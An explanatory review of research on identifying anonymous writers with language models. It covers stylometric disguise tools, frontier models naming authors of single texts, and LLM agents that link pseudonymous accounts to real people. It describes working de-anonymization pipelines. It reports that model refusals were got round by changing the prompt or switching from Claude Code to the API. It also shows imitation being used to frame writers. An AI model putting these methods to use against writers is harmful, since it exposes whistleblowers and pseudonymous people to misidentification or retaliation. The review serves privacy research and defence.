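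Shetty and colleagues' system, A4NT, learns to rewrite text in another style. Because hardly any data exist that pair the same sentences in two styles, A4NT trains two networks against each other. One rewrites a sentence by, say, a younger writer, and the other judges whether the result reads like an older writer's work. The first network learns to fool the second, with a penalty for changing the meaning. A4NT fooled classifiers of age, gender and identity, but Mahmood and colleagues say that it did not preserve meaning when hiding identity, especially in long documents.

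Rewriting can also imitate a chosen author without access to the investigator's classifier, at least when the original and imitated authors are both language models (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*).

### Hiding the author, keeping the meaning and sounding natural

A general-purpose language model can rewrite a text without special training. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a small version of Meta's Llama five samples of a person's writing and had it describe the person's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. They then told it to rewrite other texts by that person without those habits.

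They measured how well a classifier still recognised the authors by its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The rewriting cut F1 from 66 to 26 out of 100 for ten bloggers, and from 77 to 21 for nine people who wrote Google reviews.

The table compares several methods on the blogs. Similarity measures how close the embeddings of the original and the rewrite are, as a rough guide to whether the meaning survived. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. A perplexity of 41 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 41 equally likely tokens. A very high value usually indicates garbled writing.

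| Version of the blog posts | Author F1 | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 | 1.00 | 41 |
| Light random noise | 60.6 | 0.83 | 905 |
| Guided rewrite by MiniCPM, another small model | 49.5 | 0.82 | 62 |
| Plain paraphrase by Llama | 36.6 | 0.75 | 56 |
| ALISON, which replaces an author's typical phrases | 29.5 | 0.70 | 368 |
| Guided rewrite by Llama | 26.0 | 0.70 | 42 |
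| Heavy random noise | 7.1 | 0.59 | 8,770 |

With each row down the table, the author is better hidden, but the text usually keeps less of its meaning and never more. One reason is that a classifier can recognise bloggers by the subjects they write about, so removing content also removes evidence of who wrote the text. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that F1 can't separate this effect from that of disguising style.

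Fluency does not follow the same pattern. ALISON and the guided Llama rewrite hide authors about equally well and have the same similarity, but Llama's text is nearly as predictable as the original. A measure that ignores fluency can therefore be badly misleading. Khan and colleagues calculate one such measure, relative gain, by subtracting the share of F1 that remains from the share of similarity that remains:

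- Guided rewrite by Llama: 0.70 − 26.0/66.5 = 0.31
- Heavy random noise: 0.59 − 7.1/66.5 = 0.48

By this measure, the unreadable text wins. When the researchers include perplexity, Llama's rewrite scores 0.44 and the noisy text 0.19.

A rewrite can score well on all three measures and still change the meaning. In one example, a blogger's article "on human stupidity" became a piece about "human behavior patterns". The new wording sounds natural and keeps roughly the same subject, but drops the blogger's opinion. A whistleblower's complaint could lose an accusation in the same way, so the writer has to check every sentence.

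The profile of the writer's habits may be unnecessary. When Khan and colleagues left it out and asked Llama for a neutral style, F1 on the blogs was 24, slightly lower than with the profile, and similarity was almost the same at 0.69. On the reviews, F1 was 23 without the profile and 21 with it.

### SALA: using an attacker's reasons to guide the disguise

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, first built a system to identify journalists and then used its explanations to hide them. The system is an agent, meaning a language model that can use tools and carry out a task in several steps. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and works as follows:

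1. It extracts an article's topic, date and likely place of publication.
2. It searches for possible authors and samples of their work.
3. It compares the article with each candidate's writing.
4. It identifies which features contributed most to the match.

Their comparison method is called SALA, for Stylometry-Assisted LLM Analysis. Ordinary software measures features such as average word length, sentence length, punctuation, the share of words used only once and a readability score. The language model adds ratings of tone and subjectivity and a short description of the style. They then give the model all these values for both sides of the comparison and ask how likely it is that one person wrote both.

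The model was unreliable without the measurements. When it compared individual articles directly, it kept finding large differences in style even between two formal news reports.

Zhang and Zhang tested SALA on large collections of news articles. In the targeted test, half of the articles came from journalists the attacker was looking for. In the open-world test, the agent had to find the author without being given any names. It could search a database of other articles from the same collections, but the researchers had left some authors out.

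| Test | Comparing embeddings | Language model alone | SALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target, F1 | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.827 |
| Three targets, F1 | 0.167 | 0.198 | 0.595 |
| Open world, first guess right | 3.5% | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| Open world, author in first three guesses | 7.7% | 9.2% | 15.6% |

The targeted figures are based on 500 articles per journalist. With ten articles and one target, SALA's F1 was only 0.674, so the method is a greater danger to people with a long public record. SALA also needed the database. With it, the true author was among the first 20 candidates for 78.1% of articles, compared with 1.2% when the agent relied on web search and its own knowledge.

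For the defence, the agent turns its reasons for a match into editing advice. If it identified a journalist by their long sentences and technical terms, it suggests varying the sentences and replacing the terms. Either a language model or the journalist can then revise the article using this advice.

| Version of the article | One target, F1 | Open world, author in first three guesses |
|---|---|---|
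| Original | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewrite | 0.561 | 1.2% |

Plain paraphrasing did little against an attacker who already had a suspect. Zhang and Zhang attribute this to paraphrasing's preserving sentence structure and broader phrasing. Paraphrasing helped much more in the open-world test, perhaps because it changes some of the keywords the agent uses to find candidates. The guided rewrite brought the targeted score close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

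This test favoured the writer, who got advice from the same agent that then tried to identify the article's author. Few contributors will have the investigator's notes, and Mutant-X shows how much protection can disappear when the investigator uses another classifier. Zhang and Zhang also checked that the rewrites kept their meaning but give no similarity scores, so it is unclear how much content the journalists would have lost. GPT-4.1 is also weaker at identifying authors than Claude Fable 5.2, which named Reddit users from single comments.

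### Investigators who train on rewritten text

Retraining classifiers weakens disguises of prose, as it did for code. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) tested this with 15 bloggers in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*. One of the disguises they tested, DS-PAN, simplifies sentences by fixed rules.

| Classifier's training data | Accuracy on Mutant-X text | Accuracy on DS-PAN text |
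|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| Posts rewritten by both tools | 69.0% | 63.9% |
| Posts rewritten by the same tool | 75.7% | 68.6% |

Accuracy on undisguised posts was 76.7%. A classifier trained on Mutant-X's output recovered almost all of the accuracy lost to disguise. An investigator who didn't know which of the two tools the writer had used still recovered most of it.

Suppose Ana usually writes "since" and Ben usually writes "because", and a tool changes "since" to "as" and "because" to "for". A classifier trained on their original posts has learned nothing useful about "as", so it may name the wrong person. But an investigator can run the same tool on Ana's and Ben's signed posts and retrain the classifier, which then learns that "as" points to Ana. The tool would remove this clue only if it gave both writers the same word. Habits the tool doesn't change, such as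 punctuation, also remain as clues.

A language model that rewrites everyone in a neutral style is more likely to merge such differences, which may explain why Khan and colleagues' method held up better. When they retrained the classifier on rewritten reviews, its F1 rose from 21 to 35, still far below the original 77. The two experiments used different texts and classifiers, so the comparison is rough. Zhang and Zhang didn't test a retrained attacker.

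### Whether polished writing makes people harder to tell apart

Many people now have an assistant polish their writing without trying to disguise it. To measure how this affects variety, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rephrase or correct the grammar of 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research papers from before ChatGPT's release. In their summary, the researchers report that the spread (variance) of the texts' writing complexity scores fell by 21% to 50%. But it rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of research papers, although that increase could have been due to chance.

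They also followed Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts over several years. Variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's release, but other things changed in those years too. For local news, the amount of AI-written text did not significantly predict the decline.

Less variety doesn't necessarily make individual writers harder to identify, and Sourati and colleagues didn't test authorship. Identification depends on how the variance divides:

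Total variance = variance between writers + variance within each writer's work

Suppose the total variance is 0.008, half of it between writers and half within each writer's work, and polishing reduces the total to 0.004. If both parts fall to 0.002, the writers are as easy to tell apart by this measure as before, because each writer's work has become more consistent as the writers have become more alike. If the variance between writers falls to 0.001 and the variance within their work falls to 0.003, identification gets harder. The study reports only the total, so readers can't tell whether polishing made identification harder. It also reduces complexity to a single score, while an authorship classifier may use hundreds of features.

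The study's closest evidence comes from classifiers that predict personal traits. Their F1 scores fell by about 0.06 on average after the text was rewritten, but stayed above chance. The score fell from 0.69 to 0.62 for gender, where chance is about 0.50, and from 0.35 to 0.26 for age group, where chance is 0.24. Polishing therefore removes some, but not all, of the information about the writer that classifiers trained on unpolished text can use.

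Khan and colleagues and Zhang and Zhang provide more direct evidence, because the plain paraphrases they tested did make authors harder to identify. But in both studies the investigator's samples were unpolished, as they would be for someone who polishes an anonymous post but has years of older writing under a real name. Someone who uses the same assistant for everything may get less protection, because an investigator can train on polished samples, much as Zhai and colleagues trained on text disguised by Mutant-X.

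## Tests of language models asked who wrote a text

In a newer method, someone pastes a single text into a language model and asks who wrote it, with no list of candidates, reference samples or web search. The model can use only what it learned in training. In the experiments on disguised prose, the investigators all had samples of their suspects' writing or a database in which to find them.

Language models can sometimes identify who wrote a text because web pages often show a name or username next to what that person wrote. A model that learns to predict the next token on such pages also learns, to some extent, which subjects, phrases and punctuation go with which name. It can then apply those associations to a text it wasn't trained on.

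### Writers who tested the method on themselves

Kelsey Piper's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, describes the best-known trial, from April 2026. Piper, a journalist who has published a great deal online, gave Claude Opus 4.7, then a new Anthropic model, 125 words of an unpublished draft about the television series *Servant of the People*, and it named her as the author. ChatGPT named Matt Yglesias and Gemini named Scott Alexander, both well-known bloggers.

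Piper had turned memory off and used a private chat, which makes it less likely that the software identified her from her account details. She got the same result through the API, the interface that programmers use, and a friend got it on another computer. Account settings can still affect the answer. One reader who repeated the test at first got other names, then noticed that they came from a list of favourite writers in the reader's settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

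Piper is a political columnist, so a draft political column was easy to attribute to her, and she tried other kinds of writing. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. The essay is weaker evidence of a lasting style because it describes competitive debating, which she had also written about publicly.

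Other writers had mixed results. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all named one blogger from three short unpublished passages, but none of them identified the blogger from four college application drafts written in 2003. Another person tried eight texts and got four correct answers, mostly for texts on subjects that person was already known for.

Piper also tested Claude on writing by friends who publish little under their real names, and it couldn't name them. Given one friend's messages from a private Discord channel, it named two other people from the channel, one of whom was Piper. It attributed a second friend's writing to a third friend. Piper thinks people pick up writing habits from their social circle, so the model can identify the right group even when it names the wrong person.

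The explanations were often nonsense. Claude's explanation for one correct answer was that effective altruists, members of a charity movement Piper has ties to, famously love the film she had reviewed, which she doubts. She suspects that the models respond to patterns they can't describe and make up the reasons afterwards. A persuasive explanation therefore adds no support for the name a model gives.

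### Whether only famous writers are at risk

Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, interprets the misnamed friends differently and argues that Piper is the best-known writer in her niche, so Claude tends to give her name for any text that sounds like it. Mills has blogged for years under a real name, but Claude failed to identify Mills from a full published post, even though the pasted text accidentally included the blog's title. An academic who commented on the article had hundreds of pages of technical writing online, but Claude couldn't connect them to the academic's travel writing.

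Bayes' rule, which Hu and colleagues used to compare listed candidates, also shows why guesses might drift towards famous people:

P(a | u) ∝ P(u | a) × P(a)

P(a), the probability of author a before anyone reads the text u, was the same for every candidate on the short list. Without a list, P(a) matters a great deal. Suppose a message fits a friend's style five times as well as Piper's, but Piper's name is 200 times as common as the friend's in the training data. If the model weighted the names by how common they are, the odds would be 200/5, or 40 to 1, in favour of Piper. Language models don't explicitly calculate this, but their training could have much the same effect.

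Nobody reported how often Claude credits Piper with essays by strangers who have similar interests, so it's hard to say how impressive the correct answers in her trials are. One reader suggested that she was a likely guess simply because she is known for asking chatbots to guess authors. People who get a striking result are also more likely to publish it.

### A test on 15,136 unpublished reviews

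*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test. The researchers gave five models 18,677 texts, one at a time, and asked for the author's name, the supporting evidence and a confidence level. The texts were either private or had appeared online after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They used APIs for almost everything because, in an early run, a coding tool had quoted the account holder's email address when naming that person as an author.

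The largest set came from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which doesn't tell authors who reviewed their papers. It contained 15,136 unpublished reviews by 3,342 people. Hal Daumé, one of the researchers, had helped run the conference and did this part of the experiment alone so that his colleagues had no access to the reviews.

The table shows the percentage of texts for which each model gave the right author.

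| Texts | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,136 ICML reviews | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| 398 other private reviews | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,559 public journal reviews | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| 120 new papers on language technology | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
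| 206 stories and novel excerpts | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,258 Reddit comments | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Someone guessing at random from a list of all 3,342 ICML reviewers would be right only 0.03% of the time, and the models didn't have that list. The papers are an easier test than the other texts because naming any co-author counted as correct.

The ICML result is the most convincing because the models could not have learned from any web page who wrote those reviews. Fable 5.2's results on the public texts are slightly less certain. Anthropic released it about ten days after the researchers finished collecting the texts, so some of them could in principle have entered its later training. Opus 5.5 came out before any of those texts existed and still identified the account behind 17% of the Reddit comments.

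Six people contributed the other 398 private reviews, which they had written for 26 conferences and workshops. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of the ordinary reviews, but only 31% of the meta-reviews, which are much shorter. Opus 5.5 identified senior reviewers far more often, correctly attributing 66% of ordinary reviews by the two most senior people and 23% of those by the other four.

ICML publishes the names of reviewers who agree to be named, so an investigator could easily give a model a list of candidates. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the 2020 list, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. It could have scored at most 84.1%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

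### Who the models can name

On Reddit, accuracy depended heavily on how much a person had posted. The next table groups comments by how many posts and comments the account had made in the same community over a year.

| Posts and comments in a year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 correct | Opus 5.5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
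| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

Accuracy also varied with the subject of the forum. Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 79% of comments in a C++ forum and 50% in one about programming-language design, but only 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may have collected more text from programming forums to improve their models' coding. Open-source contributors who also discuss their work on Reddit may therefore be easier to identify than most people.

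These results are limited to comments of at least 200 words, far longer than a typical reply. The model also returned only a username, which may be a pseudonym. A username is enough to connect a comment from a throwaway account to someone's main account, but finding the person behind the main account takes further work.

The best predictor of success was the model's own rating, from 0 to 3, of how familiar it was with a name. The researchers asked for this rating separately, without showing the model any of the person's text. In five runs of the Reddit test, Fable 5.2 was right every time for 92.7% of comments by users it had rated 3, and for 0.4% of comments by users it had rated 0. On the ICML reviews, it named the reviewer 76% of the time when the reviewer's rating was 3 and never when it was 0.

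Accounts with low ratings can still be identified, though. Gemini 4 Argon correctly identified the accounts behind 126 Reddit comments, 70 of which came from accounts it had rated below 1.5. Claude also reliably named a minor blogger who repeated Piper's trial, even though it claimed not to know the blogger.

Mills was largely right about people with little public writing, but "famous" is too narrow a description of the others. Fame does help with fiction. Fable 5.2 named the author of all 34 stories by writers whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book review site, and 4% of stories by writers with no profile there. But an account with 500 posts in a C++ forum isn't famous. Among ICML reviewers, citation counts, a rough measure of academic standing, barely predicted who was identifiable. A better but still fairly weak predictor was how often a person's name appeared near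 the name of a major machine-learning conference in a large collection of web text.

More computation can also help a model identify people who are only slightly familiar to it. Desai and colleagues varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 had rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8.4% at the lowest setting to 44.2% at the highest. There were only 19 such accounts, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but Opus 5.5 and Argon also improved most on this group. For very familiar accounts, Fable 5.2 was right about 90% of the time at every setting. For unfamiliar accounts, it was right about 8% of the time at the highest setting and never at lower ones.

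### Subject and style

A model might name a reviewer because few people work on the topic, without recognising their prose. One reviewer in *Nature Sustainability*, for example, had described themselves as "primarily a wellbeing researcher". Fable 5.2 named the right person, citing this phrase, a specialist view about economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. The first two clues are about the subject, and they probably contributed most to the identification.

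Desai and colleagues tried to measure how well a model could identify a text's author from its subject alone. For 34 recent papers, they gave Opus 5.5 either keywords or the title and abstract and asked who works on the problem. They ran a similar test on the public reviews, using the title and abstract of the paper under review.

| What Opus 5.5 received | Right author |
|---|---|
| Five keywords from a paper | 12% |
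| Title and abstract of a paper | 53% |
| Full text of a paper | 76% |
| Title and abstract of the reviewed paper | 2.0% |
| Full text of a review | 28.4% |

A paper's title and abstract alone account for much of the models' success in identifying who wrote it, but almost none of their success in identifying who reviewed it. This makes sense because many people could review any given paper.

The gap between the rows measures more than style, because a full review also contains the reviewer's opinions, favourite objections and citations. Fable 5.2 was right on 80% of the public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, compared with 17% of those that didn't. Only 106 of the 1,559 public reviews had such a citation, so self-citation explains a minority of the correct answers.

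In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave older models only a paper's title and abstract and asked them to pick its author from five researchers. The best model was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11%, which is worse than guessing, so chance is the better comparison. The models did much better when the wrong candidates worked in unrelated fields, but they still beat chance among specialists in the same area. Gloire and Mitra conclude that researchers have recognisable ways of framing a problem. Such a habit falls somewhere between subject and style, and removing names and citations from a paper wouldn't hide it.

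### Wrong names and refusals

On the public texts, Fable 5.2 named the right author 27% of the time, and its other answers were wrong or named nobody. It gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. These answers included about 80% of all its correct ones.

Fable 5.2 was rarely seriously overconfident. It named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 3.3% for Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's confidence was almost useless as a guide to accuracy, since only 7% of its answers with at least 25% confidence were right.

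An investigator can also ask the same question repeatedly. A consistent answer is useful evidence, though it can still be wrong. In the five runs on Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the same answer every time for 404 of 1,240 comments, and 310 of those answers (77%) were right.

These rates come from collections with many prolific writers. Few authors of anonymous complaints at an ordinary company would have much writing in the model's training data, so a larger share of the names it gives could be wrong. It might instead name someone like Piper, who was in the same channel as her friend but hadn't written the message.

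Someone could also frame a writer by imitating their style. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users, giving it only a username and a community. They then asked the same model who had written each comment. For 45% of the 166 accounts that it had rated familiar and could identify from real comments, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the target. The test doesn't show whether a human reader would believe the imitations.

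Refusals offered little protection through the API. Fable 5.2 refused, or Anthropic blocked the answer, for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the same model gave no answer for 323. In a separate test on 500 comments, it named someone 34 times through Claude Code and 296 times through the API when given a short, direct question. With the study's longer prompt, these figures rose to 291 and 480. The most common reason it gave for refusing was the harm of naming the wrong person. An investigator can change the prompt or switch from Claude Code to the API, much as Piper did when Claude was reluctant to say who wrote a college application.

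The explanations in this study were more accurate than those Piper got. The researchers extracted factual claims from four models' explanations for 2,000 ICML reviews, not including Fable 5.2's, and had Argon check the claims against web searches. Argon found support for 95.9% of the claims it could assess. But a fact about a reviewer can be true without being what led the model to the name, so this doesn't settle Piper's doubt about invented reasons.

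### Rewriting as a defence

The researchers had Argon rewrite each text twice to hide the author's style while keeping the content. They then tried to identify the authors again with Argon and Opus 5.5. The table gives the results for Opus 5.5, averaged over the two rewrites.

| Texts | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Public reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% |
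| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% |

If the rewrites kept the content, the large drop for private reviews suggests that wording was important there. The small drop for papers suggests that the models mostly used subject matter, which a paraphrase cannot hide without changing what the paper is about.

Rewriting did little to hide well-known writers. Opus 5.5 correctly named the writer for 32 of the 34 stories by people it rated very familiar, and for an average of 27.5 after the stories were rewritten. The researchers didn't repeat this test with Fable 5.2, which would probably have identified more writers.

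Having a model write the whole text may hide the author better. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, labelled 770 of the public journal reviews as AI-written. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of these, compared with 45.4% of the reviews Pangram labelled as human-written. The comparison was not controlled. Reviewers who leave the writing to AI may also be less well known, and the prompt asked specifically for a human author.

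Deleting old posts won't help against models already trained on them. It might keep the posts out of future training data, unless someone has kept a copy.

### The missing test on code

Nobody seems to have run the same test on source code by human programmers. Choi and colleagues asked language models to attribute human-written code, but gave them a reference file for each candidate. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether models could recognize programs they had written and found accuracy close to chance. When the models chose between two programs, their choices mostly followed length and documentation.

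The results for prose may not hold for source code. Public repositories often show who wrote what, so a model could learn to associate a programmer's name with certain habits. But shared files and copied code make those attributions less reliable, as they did in the tests on software repositories. A fair test would use functions written after the model's release and remove names, licence notices and comments that identify the project. It would also need a baseline in which the model receives only a description of what the code does, because a specialist in network drivers may be easy to identify from the code's purpose alone.

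## Experiments in linking anonymous accounts to people

The content of anonymous posts can identify a writer even if they disguise the style of every sentence. Writers often mention a city, a job or an unusual hobby in their posts, and may mention the same things in their public profiles. Paraphrasing a post without changing its meaning preserves these clues.

### Clues of content and clues of style

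Suppose an anonymous contributor mentions in three separate posts that they live in a city of 500,000 people, write software for a living and keep bees. If one resident in 100 writes software for a living, 5,000 people remain. If one in 1,000 of those keeps bees, five remain. An investigator could narrow the search this far using only the facts in the posts, without analyzing spelling or punctuation.

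Content can identify people even when they have written no prose. In 2008 Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymised Netflix film ratings to public profiles on IMDb, a film website. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tried the same idea with language models. They gave a model a person's ratings of two films, with some of the star ratings and dates slightly altered, and asked it to find that person among 1,000 Netflix users. GPT-5 was right 79% of the time, Claude 4.5 53%, and the older hand-designed method 56% to 60%. With eight films, all of them were right at least 97% of the time.

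The older method needs structured data, such as a table of ratings. Forum posts lack that structure, so linking an account to a person used to take an investigator hours of reading and searching. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do that work cheaply.

### A web search for 338 people

To avoid exposing anyone who was really anonymous, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, usernames, personal websites and other details that would directly identify them. The summaries could still include employers, universities, places and interests. The researchers then gave each summary to an agent that could search the web.

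The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, so its precision was 90%. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

Two smaller tests used Reddit. The agent identified 13 of 25 users of academic forums and got five wrong. Among 36 people who had asked for comments on their CVs, it identified nine and got one wrong. Lermen and colleagues think it found fewer of the second group because many discussed software without mentioning particular employers or projects.

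### What each stage adds

It is hard to tell how much of the agent's success came from the search engine. The researchers therefore built a second system that searches a fixed set of accounts and has four stages:

1. **Extract:** a language model turns a person's posts into a short profile, with facts such as their job and interests.
2. **Search:** the system compares embeddings of the profiles and keeps the most similar candidates.
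3. **Reason:** a language model compares those candidates in more detail and picks one or none.
4. **Calibrate:** the system scores its confidence in each match, so that the investigator can discard the doubtful ones.

The main test was to start from each of 987 LinkedIn profiles and find that person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Here the investigator already knows the person and wants to find the pseudonym, which is the reverse of the agent's task. The table shows recall when the confidence threshold is set for 90% or 99% precision.

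| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, using 332 fixed attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Embeddings are good at finding people with similar careers, but many programmers have similar careers. The reasoning stage can detect when a candidate's dates or employers don't fit. This matters most when the investigator needs matches to be right 99% of the time. Elsewhere the paper reports 33.0% instead of 45.1% for what seems to be the same test and doesn't explain the difference, but even 33.0% is far above 4.4%.

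### Film fans and split histories

Few people link their accounts publicly, so Lermen and colleagues also made test pairs by splitting single Reddit accounts in two.

One test used 9,781 people who had posted in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. The researchers treated each person's posts in the main forum as one account and the rest as another, and reduced both to film reviews. Recall was 2.8% at 99% precision and 8.5% at 90%. Almost half of these people had discussed just one film in both accounts. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for them and 48.1% for people who had discussed at least ten films in both.

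The other test split 5,000 people's histories into earlier and later halves, with a one-year gap between them, and added 5,000 other accounts as decoys. The profiles could now include any detail from a person's comments, such as their town, profession or pets. At 99% precision, search alone found 16.0% of the matches, and adding the reasoning stage raised this to 20.3%.

Better calibration then raised it to 38.4%. A language model compared the proposed matches in pairs, picking the more plausible one each time, and these choices were used to rank all the matches. This method needs many targets at once, so it would not help someone looking for one person. It also did worse than ordinary confidence scores in the film test.

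### More candidates, fewer true matches

A larger pool contains more people who resemble the target. In the Hacker News test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these and other pool sizes:

Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

Here N is the number of candidates, so each tenfold increase in N lowers the result by about nine percentage points. For a million candidates, the formula gives about 45%, and a similar extrapolation from the split histories gives about 35%. Both estimates go well beyond the largest pool tested, and the researchers describe the second as coarse.

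The chance that a match exists may matter more. Every target in the tests so far had a matching account, but a real target may not have one. The paper gives precision as

Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of targets who have a match, T is the share of those whom the system identifies correctly, and M is the share for whom it picks the wrong account. F is the share of people without a match for whom it picks an account anyway.

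Suppose a system links 40% of the accounts that have a match to the right person and 2% to the wrong person, and also links 2% of the accounts that have no match to someone. If every account has a match, precision (the share of links that are correct) is 0.40/0.42, or about 95%. If only one account in 100 has a match, precision falls to about 17%, even though the system compares accounts just as well. A higher threshold for declaring a match restores precision but lowers recall.

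Lermen and colleagues estimated that a version of their system without the pairwise ranking could still find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

That estimate is very uncertain. It requires the system to wrongly name someone for no more than about one in a million people without a match, but the test included only 5,000 such people. Even if the system made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000, which would lower precision to about 1.5%.

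### Why recall may not carry over

People who link their Hacker News account to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, so they probably mention their work more freely than someone who opened an account to complain about an employer. Removing the link afterwards doesn't change what they wrote. In the split histories, both halves come from one person using one account, while someone with a separate anonymous account may discuss other subjects there. Lermen and colleagues therefore say that their tests may overestimate recall.

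They do expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over from the test accounts to ordinary ones. They argue that a well-calibrated system should abstain when the evidence is weak, so it should not make more mistakes about ordinary accounts.

This is plausible, but it doesn't mean the names the system gives will be as reliable. If T in the example falls from 40% to 4% and M stays at 2%, precision falls from 95% to 67% even when everyone has a match, because there are fewer right guesses and just as many wrong ones.

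The web agent's error rate also varied between groups. The agent named the wrong person for 7% of the Hacker News users, 20% of the academics and 3% of the people who wanted comments on their CVs. This is weak evidence against the researchers' argument, because the Reddit groups were small and the agent had no adjustable threshold, but it is a reason not to rely on one error rate everywhere.

### Interviews with the names removed

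In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after redacting some identifying details. These participants, unlike the forum users, had not revealed who they were.

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) was the first to report matching the anonymous interviews to people. The interviewer had asked scientists to describe a recent project, and 24 of them mentioned published work. A language model with web search found the publication for six of the 24. Processing each interview cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author and so identify the scientist.

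Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Four other studies searched the same interviews. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, and *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) covered all 1,250.

| Study | Interviews searched | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 |
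| Ko and colleagues | Scientists only | 6 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 |
| *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* | All 1,250 | 53 |

None of these researchers had a list of the right answers. Lermen and colleagues rejected two of the 11 scientists their agent named because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. The other nine fit, but a colleague on the same project might fit too. Wen and Li accepted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs, which removes lucky guesses but not a mistake that the model makes every time. The count of 53 includes cases that narrowed the interviewee down to a small group, such as one paper's authors.

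The two full searches found matches for only 3% to 4% of the interviews. Most participants were not scientists, and few people outside research publish a detailed account of each project.

### How much of this is style

Lermen and colleagues didn't measure how much writing style contributed. They call content the "primary signal" and leave combining content with stylometry to future work.

Style probably contributed little to their two best results. The LinkedIn profiles mainly listed jobs and education, so they contained little prose to compare. For the split histories, the researchers told the model to leave overly common traits, such as a sarcastic tone, out of its summaries, and the later stages used only those summaries. Wording could have helped more in the film test, where the final check used the text of the reviews, but recall was lowest there.

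Wording gave a clearer clue in one of the interviews, where Ko and colleagues' agent found that a scientist's remarks about research closely matched a passage on a public profile. The other clues were mostly methods, roles and dates.

Wen and Li provide the best evidence that people can be identified without their writing style. They collected facts about 822 people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit, using web pages those people had linked to. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an invented interview with each person from those facts, so the wording came from the model. The best systems still identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three of the models could name 15% to 28% from their training alone, without searching the web, as in the experiments with single texts.

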